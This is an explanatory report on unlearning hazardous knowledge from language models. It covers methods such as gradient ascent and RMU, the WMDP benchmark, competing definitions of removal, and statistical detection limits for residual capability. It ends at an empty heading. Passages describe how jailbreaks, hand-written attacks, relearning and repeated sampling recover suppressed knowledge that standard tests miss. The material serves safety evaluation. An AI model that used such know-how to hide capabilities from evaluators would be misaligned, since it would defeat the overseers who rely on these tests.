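# Detection limits for checking that a dangerous capability has been removed from an AI model

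## How dangerous knowledge is removed and how the removal is checked

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, some of which bears on how to make weapons. Researchers and developers have found ways to remove such knowledge from a model or keep it out, and they usually support a claim of success with a test score. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight removal methods. In a typical result, the top-ranked method cut the biology score of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, from 70% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 64% to 61%.

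The model could still have some of its dangerous biology knowledge with a score of 26%, even though it appears to have lost that knowledge and kept nearly everything else. A model may know a fact and still pick the wrong option, and a small amount of remaining knowledge can look the same as lucky guessing. When a laboratory finds no lead in a water sample, it also reports the smallest concentration its method would have detected, because "none found" means little without that figure. A claim of removal needs a similar figure for residual capability, which is the part of the targeted capability left in the model after the attempt to remove it.

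### Why developers want more than refusal

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that removing the knowledge gives deeper protection, because a model that lacks it cannot provide it even when jailbroken. AI developers also worry about misuse. In 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction.

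A company that keeps its model on its own servers has other defences, such as monitoring what goes in and out or withdrawing the model. It loses these defences once it publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download a copy and change it, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that the usual safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (short further training on chosen text). If the dangerous knowledge were absent, an attacker would at least have to teach it to the model from scratch.

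Li and colleagues designed their method for models that stay on a company's servers, where the provider can apply it just before customers get access. They conceded that a malicious user can trivially put the information back into a downloadable model. Their evidence was therefore never meant to cover downloadable models, where real removal is most needed.

### Routes to removal

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Most methods need two bodies of text: a forget set of material the model should lose, and a retain set of material it should keep, which helps limit damage to its other knowledge. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from research papers, including those their test questions were based on. For the retain set, they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when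 the two sets had little in common.

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents that touch on the topic from the training data. The result, called a data-filtered model, needs no unlearning because it was never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data with a keyword list and an automatic classifier, which used less than 1% of the computation that training took. Developers have to decide to filter before an expensive training run, so the method does not help with models that already exist. The same experiments confirmed that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool.

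**Gradient-based unlearning.** Ordinary training nudges the weights, over and over, so that the model gives a higher probability to the text it reads. Gradient ascent reverses the nudge on the forget set. In the notation of Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, the procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

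where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. The trouble is visible in the formula. As the probability approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so there is always more to gain by pushing further, and the pushing goes on wrecking the model long after the hazardous text has become improbable. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale.

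Researchers commonly use two repairs. One adds a term that rewards good behaviour on the retain set, weighted to balance forgetting against keeping. The other, negative preference optimization, replaces the logarithm with a loss that levels off at zero once the forget text is much less likely than in the original model, which slows the collapse. The first repair is not always enough. When Che and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain term, the biology score dropped to 25%, and the conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model in that state would fail a biology test however much biology knowledge remained in its weights, so a removal claim must always report general scores alongside the hazardous-knowledge score.

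**Representation methods** act on the model's internal activity. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a representation, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model works on what the previous layer produced. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026), which proposes a rival method, still describes RMU as one of the most widely used.

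RMU begins with the choice of one layer and a random direction $u$, which stays fixed from then on. Fine-tuning then pursues two aims at once. It drives the representation of every token of hazardous text towards the same point, $c \cdot u$, where $c$ sets the size, and it holds the representations of harmless text close to where they were in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t) \rVert^2 .$$

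Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in the model under treatment, $h_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is its representation in the original model, and $\alpha$ is the weight on staying close to the original. After training, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for every hazardous token and can make little use of it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes the effect as close to a switch, because once the model detects a hazardous concept, its representations stay distorted for the rest of the prompt.

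RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the score on MMLU's virology questions, which a medical student might meet, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. Li and colleagues attributed this drop to the retain set, since Wikipedia articles give the method little guidance on which virology knowledge to keep. They also wrote that, because the fine-tuning alters only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

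Representation rerouting, the method behind the 26% in the opening example, instead turns the representations of hazardous text until they are at right angles to those the original model produced. With both methods, the scrambled signal may hide knowledge that the rest of the network still holds. Ren and colleagues therefore classify RMU as suppression, which leaves information in the weights but makes it harder to bring out, and gradient ascent as removal, which takes the information out. These categories reflect each method's aim, and Ren and colleagues also cite growing evidence that gradient ascent only suppresses information in practice.

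### WMDP, the usual test

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to give developers of unlearning methods a common target. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Some sources give the total as 4,157, which was the size of the first release, announced by the Center for AI Safety before Li and colleagues trimmed the set. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

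Each question has four options. In the standard procedure, the tester shows the model the question and options without worked examples. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. The model cannot decline to answer, so ordinary refusal training does not hide its knowledge as it would in a conversation. Guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score close to that.

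WMDP measures dangerous knowledge by proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues distinguished general knowledge that everyone should keep, knowledge that would directly serve an attack, and a middle band of precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. WMDP draws its questions from the middle band. For example, it covers research on making known pathogens more transmissible, on the reasoning that a model without that background will also lack much of what it takes to design a new virus. Experts flagged anything too sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed it.

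WMDP's developers used those discarded questions as one check on the proxy. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after RMU. Both times, the model's scores were close to its scores on WMDP. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive ones, although it comes from a single model, a single unlearning method and the same multiple-choice format.

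Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score on WMDP may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They add that a low-scoring model likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help. Every removal claim depends on this second inference, but the limitations they list weaken it. A model can earn the same credit for a memorised sentence as for real understanding, and many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. The format also doesn't test abilities that appear only in longer tasks, such as helping someone plan an attack. An unlearning method could therefore remove the textbook answers but leave a good deal of practical skill that four-option questions don't measure. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

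Testers can go beyond the standard WMDP score in two ways. The first is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance, for instance by rewording questions or searching for prompts that unlock an answer. The standard score involves almost no elicitation, since it uses one fixed wording and a single attempt. The second is a relearning test, which briefly trains the model further and measures how quickly the lost knowledge returns. If the knowledge returns faster or more fully than the training material could have taught it, some of it was probably never removed.

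### Removal in 2026

Work on unlearning in 2026 extends well beyond weapons. Other motives include copyright disputes and European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes unlearning as a security control for models in hospitals, banks and law offices, where an intruder could extract private data or attack techniques stored in the model.

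The set-up for research on removing hazardous knowledge has changed little since 2024. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* tested a new method on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, the latter also used by Li and colleagues, with the WMDP documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Both models are very small by current standards, so good results on them are weak evidence about frontier systems. Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge calls for the strictest grade of removal, in which the model becomes equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set. They reviewed the gradient-based methods published up to the middle of 2026 and found none that achieves this.

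## What it means for a capability to be gone

The strictest grade of removal that Shankar and colleagues describe is only one of the things people mean when they say a capability is gone. A detection limit always applies to a particular quantity. A water laboratory states its limit for lead in micrograms per litre, but researchers who test language models have not agreed on what to measure or which unit to use. They use at least four standards, and a model can meet one while failing another. The standards concern what information remains in the weights, how closely the model resembles one trained without the material, how much effort it takes to restore the capability, and what a realistic user can get out of the model.

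### Knowledge and capability

WMDP mostly tests knowledge, but the concern is what someone could do with the model's help. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge, divides the weights into shares for facts such as names and dates, procedural skills such as reasoning and tool use, and language itself. Better training can make the skills more compact, but each stored fact takes up some minimum space. Someone who wants help with a laboratory protocol needs both facts and skills from the model.

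A capability is the ability to succeed at some kind of task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score, over many questions and many ways of asking them, is well above a baseline and remains so when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if prompting, or adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, can bring it out, and absent if producing it would require training.

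Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish having an ability from showing it. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room, and a model likewise keeps an ability that a clumsy prompt fails to bring out. A claim that a capability is absent therefore covers every way of prompting the model, and testers can try only some of them. One right answer is also weak evidence that a model has a capability, since a program that prints random words would sometimes print the right ones.

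### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, illustrate their standard with the year the World Health Organization began, 1948. In a hypothetical world that differs only in that the organization began in 1949, a developer trains the same model on texts with that year in them and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds should differ only because of randomness in training, and nobody could tell from the weights which world they came from.

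In symbols, $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights after training, and $U$ is the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. Mutual information of zero means that someone with full access to the weights could do no better than toss a coin.

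Removing a capability is a stricter requirement than producing a low score. Suppose a method trains the model to answer 1949 to a question whose correct answer is a different year. The model's accuracy on that question is zero, but someone can still recover the correct year from the weights, because it is the one the model avoids.

Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method could be expected to undo that inference. A developer can't check the condition directly, because the only world available is the one in which the answer is 1948. Deeb and Roger instead estimated whether it held by retraining unlearned models on some of the removed facts and testing whether other, unrelated ones came back. They largely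 did.

### A match with a model trained without the material

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use a different yardstick, namely the model that the developer would have had without the forget set. Training involves random choices, so the comparison is between two spreads of possible models. A common definition requires, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] + \delta,$$

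and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two spreads are identical. Small positive values allow a small difference.

A model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. The retrained model may get some right because other documents contain the same facts, or because it can work the answers out, and the unlearned model should then get them right too. Pushing its score below the retrained model's would depart from the standard.

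What it means for a capability to be gone depends heavily on which data the developer leaves out of the imagined retraining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that recognises shapes. If the forget set contains two circles and a star, a model retrained without them still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star because stars were rare. To lose circles, it would have to train without any circles at all. The papers in the forget set for WMDP biology are like the two circles, because a model trained without them could learn much of the same virology from other sources. The data-filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are closer to a model trained without any circles, because the filter targeted the whole topic. Some capabilities have no natural set of documents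 to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from many kinds of picture.

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so some of the most direct comparisons between unlearned and retrained models use small image classifiers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten classifiers from scratch without one class of images and used the spread among them as the reference. A classifier treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB scored 0% on the forgotten class, the same as a retrained model. But its internal representations of those images had a similarity of only 0.52 to those of the ten reference models, on a scale that ends at 1, compared with 0.80 for one more retrained model. Yong and colleagues also proved that a model can give the same outputs as a retrained one on every example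 in the data and still differ internally. They treat a result within the reference range as "no signature" of a difference, not as proof of forgetting.

An unlearned model and a retrained one can also give different outputs when the inputs change slightly. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that for more than 7% of the forgotten images in a standard collection, an unlearned classifier still recognised the image after a tiny alteration when a retrained classifier did not. The figure may not apply to language models, but rewording a question is a similar alteration, and a test with one fixed wording would miss any knowledge that shows only under another.

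### A recovery cost as high as first learning

A model with a latent capability and a model without it can have the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by how much information further training has to put in. The model meets the training examples one at a time. Before each update, the tester records how improbable the model found the correct answer. An answer with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one that the model gave a 25% chance costs 2 bits and one it was sure of costs nothing. From each cost the tester subtracts the average cost of a fresh example for the fully trained model, and adds up the differences:

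$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average test loss. The total, called excess description length, is the information the model absorbed and can apply to new cases. It is about zero for random labels, because memorising them does not help the model with new cases.

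A few examples may be enough to elicit a latent capability, since they only have to show the model which of its existing abilities to use. A new capability with many parts needs examples of every part. For unlearning, the standard would be that the treated model must absorb as much from training to regain the capability as a model that never had it must absorb to learn it. Donoway and colleagues support their measure with proofs and toy models, and leave the experiments to a companion paper.

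The amount of training needed to recover a capability depends on the training method and many other factors besides what the model remembers. A generally able model may learn any new biology quickly. Some unlearning methods deliberately slow fine-tuning, which delays recovery without removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore object that the number of training steps needed for recovery has no reliable baseline. A tester who sees the knowledge return cannot tell from the number of steps alone whether it was hidden or newly learned. The obvious baseline is an equally able model that never had the material, but developers rarely have one.

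### No realistic user can bring it out

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that the ability to make a toxic molecule depends on what the user already knows as well as on the model. One user may already have a recipe and need only an explanation of its finer points, while another may lack only a single detail that is harmless in itself. The same model could be dangerous when either of them uses it but useless to someone else.

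This standard is the closest to the harm people want to prevent. But it is undefined until someone specifies the user's training, time, tools and access to the weights. It is also the least stable of the four, because a new prompting technique can change the verdict on a model whose weights haven't changed.

### Where the standards disagree

The standards give different verdicts on four hard cases. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, assuming that the first three models were trained without the targeted material.

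| Case | No information in the weights | Match with a retrained model | Full recovery cost | No realistic user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can guess the fact from general knowledge | Does not apply | Gone | Gone, though the cost is tiny | Not gone |
| The model can rebuild the skill from permitted knowledge | Does not apply | Gone | Gone, though the cost may be small | Not gone for a user who can guide it |
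| The model lacks the facts but can use them when supplied | Gone | Gone | Gone | Depends on what the user can supply |
| The model hides each fact separately | Not gone | Not gone | May look gone | May look gone |

Bogen and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly guesses a private fact even though the data was perfectly deleted. A developer retrains the model without one person's records. A user then types in that person's address and other details, and the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people.

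Rebuilding is the more worrying case for weapons. Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all school chemistry would probably be too broad. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include personal photographs that show the character.

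The model that lacks facts but can use them resembles the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, which could still work with hazardous information they were given. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes *natural capability*, the probability of success with no help, from *intrinsic capability*, the probability of success when the tester supplies the correct prerequisites. Removing facts should lower natural capability but may leave intrinsic capability unchanged. The tester has to be careful about what to supply, though. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to reply "57" to every question and then asking it for 23 + 34. Its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add.

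Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could fail if a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others. An attacker would then have to recover the facts one by one, so the capability could look hard or impossible to recover even though the model still contained all the information.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

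People use "unlearning" for several of these aims, and two position papers from 2026 propose conflicting definitions. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for deleting a precisely listed set of training data, with success measured against a retrained model. They would call the other aims suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal, and they class RMU as obfuscation. Triantafillou and colleagues call the deletion of listed data "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. The papers also disagree about WMDP. Yoon and colleagues say it measures the suppression of a capability, while Triantafillou and colleagues list the removal of dangerous knowledge as a standard example of unlearning.

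The choice of word affects which tests count as evidence. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular document was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues accept it as a test of untraining, but a model could pass it on every paper in the forget set and still have knowledge of the subject from other papers.

Yoon and colleagues ask for tests of *derived capabilities*, which are abilities a model learns from the forget set but can apply to material outside it. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make its own model unlearn that data. If the model refuses those exact problems but solves new ones as well as before, it may have kept the ability it gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues would test it on new problems and compare it with a model retrained without the data,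 which might also solve some of them.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that either removal or suppression is fully achievable. In their terms, removal works on identifiable pieces of data before training, so it cannot target something like how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many documents. Suppression can target that knowledge but cannot guarantee the result. The narrow sense of "unlearning" is easier to define, but the broad sense is the relevant one for dangerous capabilities, because a model could exactly match its retrained counterpart while both contained the virology knowledge.

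### Does safety need full removal?

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing information. Making it hard enough to reach may suffice, and a model could in principle resist every jailbreak with the dangerous facts still in its weights. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that not answering is often sufficient when the only goal is to control the model's output.

How hard a capability is to reach is difficult to measure because it depends on the best attack, and testers only know about the attacks they have tried. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, which was highly robust against many automated attacks, but people broke it with hand-written ones. They conclude that direct tests tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks, and that removal is the safer target.

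This reply is good but not decisive, because nobody can observe removal directly either. Deeb and Roger say that passing their test does not guarantee that the information is gone. Their argument is strongest for downloadable models, which stay exposed to every attack that anyone later finds. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more reason to settle for making the capability hard to recover.

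### Units for what remains

Testers can express residual capability in at least four units, and no general formula converts one into another. The simplest is the share of test questions that the model answers from knowledge. This is easy to relate to a WMDP score after correcting for lucky guesses, but it gives trivial and crucial facts the same weight.

If "gone" means that no information about the capability remains in the weights, then whatever remains can be measured in bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight), or about 29 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. Picking the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so the correct letters for all 1,273 WMDP biology questions take 2,546 bits. That is about one part in eleven million of the model's capacity, by a rough calculation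 made for this report and not taken from the papers. The facts behind the answers would take more bits, but the information left in a model can clearly be a tiny share of its capacity and still matter.

An average in bits can also hide capability that remains on a small share of inputs. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves $\Delta$ bits on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs improves the average by only about $\pi\Delta$. If a hazardous topic makes up 1% of a broad test, regaining a full bit per question on that topic changes the average by only 0.01 bits.

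Researchers can measure how hard a capability is to recover in examples, training steps, computing time or money. Yong and colleagues counted how many passes through a small set of forgotten images a classifier needed to reach 90% accuracy on the lost class. Any such measurement should be compared with the same measurement for a model that was never trained on the material.

Success at a task is the measure closest to actual misuse. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a capability as the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget. Success is practically impossible below one threshold and reliable above a higher one, but a model between the two can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, though they would still have to recognise which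 attempt had worked.

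## The limit of detection of a question test

A detection limit is easiest to state as the share of questions a model can answer from knowledge, because a tester can calculate how much lucky guessing adds to the score. Chemists and physicists have long dealt with the same problem when measuring faint signals, and most of their current practice goes back to a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie on measuring radioactivity.

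### Two thresholds

An instrument usually gives some signal even when the sample contains none of the substance. Readings from blanks (samples known to lack the substance) scatter around an average, and they overlap with readings from samples that contain a trace of it. Currie therefore used two thresholds. The decision threshold is the reading above which a laboratory reports "detected". The detection limit is the true amount that will give a reading above the decision threshold with a stated high probability.

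The decision threshold is set to limit false positives, where the laboratory reports the substance in a blank, and the detection limit is set to limit false negatives, where it misses a real trace. *Determination of X-ray detection limit and applications in perovskite X-ray detectors* (Pan, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) gives Currie's multipliers for a 5% rate of each kind of error. If the laboratory knows its blanks well, the decision threshold is 1.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings scatter) above their average, and the detection limit is 3.29 above. If it has only one blank reading to compare with one sample reading, chance affects both readings, and the multipliers rise to 2.33 and 4.65.

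Many laboratories instead use a single line three standard deviations above the average blank, from a 1975 definition by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Only 0.13% of blank measurements cross that line. But the laboratory would miss half of the samples whose true signal is exactly on the line, because their readings would fall below it. Pan and colleagues also found that many papers on new X-ray detectors gave no detection limit, and that some gave one without explaining how it was obtained.

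Hospital laboratories use a version of Currie's scheme that Armbruster and Pry (2008) summarise in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*:

$$\text{LoB} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{blank}}, \qquad \text{LoD} = \text{LoB} + 1.645\,\text{SD}_{\text{low}}.$$

The limit of blank (LoB) is the decision threshold, which 95% of blank readings should not exceed. The limit of detection (LoD) is the smallest amount at which 95% of readings from a sample will exceed the LoB. The number 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average.

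The second formula requires samples that contain a small, known amount of the substance. An older shortcut was to measure about 20 blanks, add two or three standard deviations to their average, and call the result the detection limit, without showing that a sample with a real trace of the substance would give a reading above it. Armbruster and Pry quote an earlier criticism that this method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". They recommend that a manufacturer take 60 measurements of blanks and 60 of low-concentration samples, using more than one instrument. The manufacturer can then test its provisional detection limit on samples that contain exactly that amount. If more than 5% of the readings fall below the limit of blank, the provisional detection limit is too low.

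### A test for leftover leukaemia

To decide whether a patient with chronic myeloid leukaemia can stop taking medication, doctors measure RNA from a fused gene, BCR::ABL1, that marks the cancer cells. A "deep" response means the level has fallen to 0.01% or less of a standard baseline taken from untreated patients. *Standardization of molecular monitoring of CML* (White, Salmon and colleagues, 2022) reports that many patients maintain such a response for more than two years, but only about half of them stay in remission after stopping treatment. Doctors therefore cannot tell from a very low reading which patients can do without the drug.

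The guidelines assumed that every laboratory could detect the RNA with the highest efficiency, an assumption nobody had formally tested. White and colleagues sent samples known to be negative to 12 experienced laboratories, most of which ran 120 measurements. Nine had a limit of blank of zero. The other three had limits of 0.41, 2.35 and 2.57 copies of the RNA, and one of these three got a negative result in only 3 of its 120 blank measurements. A laboratory with so many false positives may report leukaemia in a patient who has none, while an insensitive laboratory may report a deep response that the patient has not reached.

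Good blanks were hard to produce. White and colleagues first tried human cell lines that were supposed to lack the fused gene, but the tests repeatedly picked up a faint signal in them. They eventually used pooled blood from people without leukaemia instead.

### From blood samples to exam questions

The same steps work for a multiple-choice test. The calculations for language models in this section are original to this report.

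The amount to detect is $r$, the share of the questions whose answers the model knows. Suppose the model gets all of those right and guesses the rest at random, with a chance $g$ of being right each time. Its expected score is

$$S = g + (1-g)\,r.$$

With four options, the chance $g$ of guessing correctly is 25%, so a model that knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest should score 32.5%. The share of answers the model knows, $r$, can be estimated from its score $S$ as $r = (S-g)/(1-g)$.

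The blank is a model that guesses every answer. Over $n$ questions its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{g(1-g)/n}$, so

$$\text{LoB} = g + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n}}.$$

For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP the standard deviation is 1.21 percentage points, and the limit of blank is 27.0%. The next step is to find the expected score $S_D$ at which only 5% of results would fall below that line:

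$$S_D - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{S_D(1-S_D)}{n}} = \text{LoB}.$$

The solution is 29.1%, which corresponds to knowing (29.1 − 25)/75, or 5.5%, of the answers. A model that knows about 69 of the 1,273 answers would still pass as a blank one time in twenty, and a model that knows fewer would pass more often.

| Questions | Limit of blank | Expected score at the limit of detection | Smallest detectable share known |
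|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 31.4% | 38.7% | 18% |
| 157 | 30.7% | 37.0% | 16% |
| 408 (WMDP chemistry) | 28.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% |
| 868 | 27.4% | 30.0% | 6.6% |
| 1,273 (WMDP biology) | 27.0% | 29.1% | 5.5% |
| 1,987 (WMDP cybersecurity) | 26.6% | 28.3% | 4.3% |

The last column is roughly $1.9/\sqrt{n}$, because the two standard deviations are nearly equal and $3.29 \times 0.433 / 0.75$ is 1.9. Halving the detection limit takes four times as many questions. A limit of 1% would take about 36,000 questions, ten times as many as WMDP contains.

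These figures depend on the chosen error rates. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates how many questions a tester needs to detect a given difference with 80% probability, a common standard in other fields. By that standard, the limit for 1,273 questions falls to about 4.1%. The figures also depend on the tester knowing that a blank would score exactly 25%. If the tester instead compares the treated model with one real blank model on a test of the same length, and chance affects the two scores independently, the limit rises from 5.5% to about 7.7%.

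The laboratory scheme has a third threshold, the limit of quantitation, above which a measurement is precise enough to use as a number. One common rule requires a standard deviation of at most 20% of the measured amount. A test with 1,273 questions meets that rule only when the model knows at least about 8.7% of the answers. Below that level, a tester may be able to say that some knowledge remains but can't reliably say how much.

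### Reading published scores

If Che and colleagues used all 1,273 biology questions, the Llama model's score, which fell from 70% to 26%, is below the limit of blank, and the correct report is "nothing detected, with a detection limit of 5.5%". Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2% after RMU is well above the limit of blank and suggests that the model could still answer about 8% of the questions without guessing. The 122 private questions that Li and colleagues used as a check are a much weaker test, because a score of 31.2% on so few questions would be just inside the range of pure guessing.

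A detection limit should also be compared with the model's original knowledge. The Llama model's score of 70% means it could answer 60% of the questions without guessing, so a limit of 5.5% is about a tenth of its original knowledge. Many experiments start with much lower scores. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a small Gemma model scored 32.2% on the cybersecurity questions before any unlearning, which means it could answer 9.6% of them without guessing. Four unlearning methods that change the weights lowered its score to between 25.1% and 26.6%. If the test used all 1,987 questions, its detection limit was 4.3%, almost half of the model's original knowledge. If a quarter of that original knowledge had survived, the test would have missed it about 42% of the time.

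Li, Duan and colleagues propose a method that reduced the score to 0%. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds a detector that makes the model answer "I don't know" when the hazardous topic comes up. For a score of 0%, the formula gives a share known of −33%, which is impossible and shows that the model was not guessing. Such a score measures how reliably the detector stops the model from answering, and is no evidence about the knowledge in the weights, which is all still there.

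The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but real models often know part of an answer. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three would score 33.3%, the same as a model that knows 11% of the answers outright. The share known is therefore best read as a convenient way to express the score, and a tester can't use it to determine which kind of knowledge remains.

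### Questions that a blank cannot answer

Most of the noise in a four-option test comes from guessing. The answer to an open-ended question, such as the name of a particular enzyme, can be almost impossible to guess. If a blank never answers correctly, the limit of blank is zero and a single right answer counts as a detection. A model that can answer a share $r$ of such questions gets all $n$ questions on a test wrong with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a detection limit of about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

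For 1,273 questions, that is 0.24%, compared with 5.5% for multiple choice. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because a model may recognise an answer it can't produce unaided. Open-ended answers also need a marker, often another language model, and markers make mistakes. If the marker wrongly accepts 1% of a blank's answers, the detection limit rises from 0.24% to about 1.1%. The leukaemia laboratories with false positives had the same problem.

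A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If a single attempt reveals the hazardous answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the chance $p$ of a leak on each attempt is 0.2%, one attempt will almost certainly show nothing, but 1,000 attempts will produce at least one leak 86% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a leak needs about $3/p$ attempts, or 1,500. *Leak@k* (2025) measured such leaks in unlearned models and found that the chance of at least one rose sharply with the number of attempts, for almost every method and setting. Tests usually have the model choose the most probable word at each step, so every attempt gives the same answer and rarer answers don't appear.

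Repeated attempts help most when the leak is confined to a few questions. Suppose a model leaks the answers to 1% of 1,273 open-ended questions, and only in 1% of attempts at those questions. One attempt at each question would reveal the leak only 12% of the time, while 64 attempts at each would reveal it 99.8% of the time. Repeated attempts do not work for multiple choice, because a blank that guesses afresh each time has a 99% chance of choosing the right option at least once in 16 attempts at a question.

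Li, Duan and colleagues applied this kind of attack to their detector-based method. With 64 attempts per question, 0.25% of questions had a leak for one model and none did for the other. That is a good result for the detector, but zero leaks in 64 attempts at a question is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 4.6% per attempt (at 95% confidence), and an attacker who cares about one answer can try far more than 64 times.

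### Failing to find knowledge and showing that little remains

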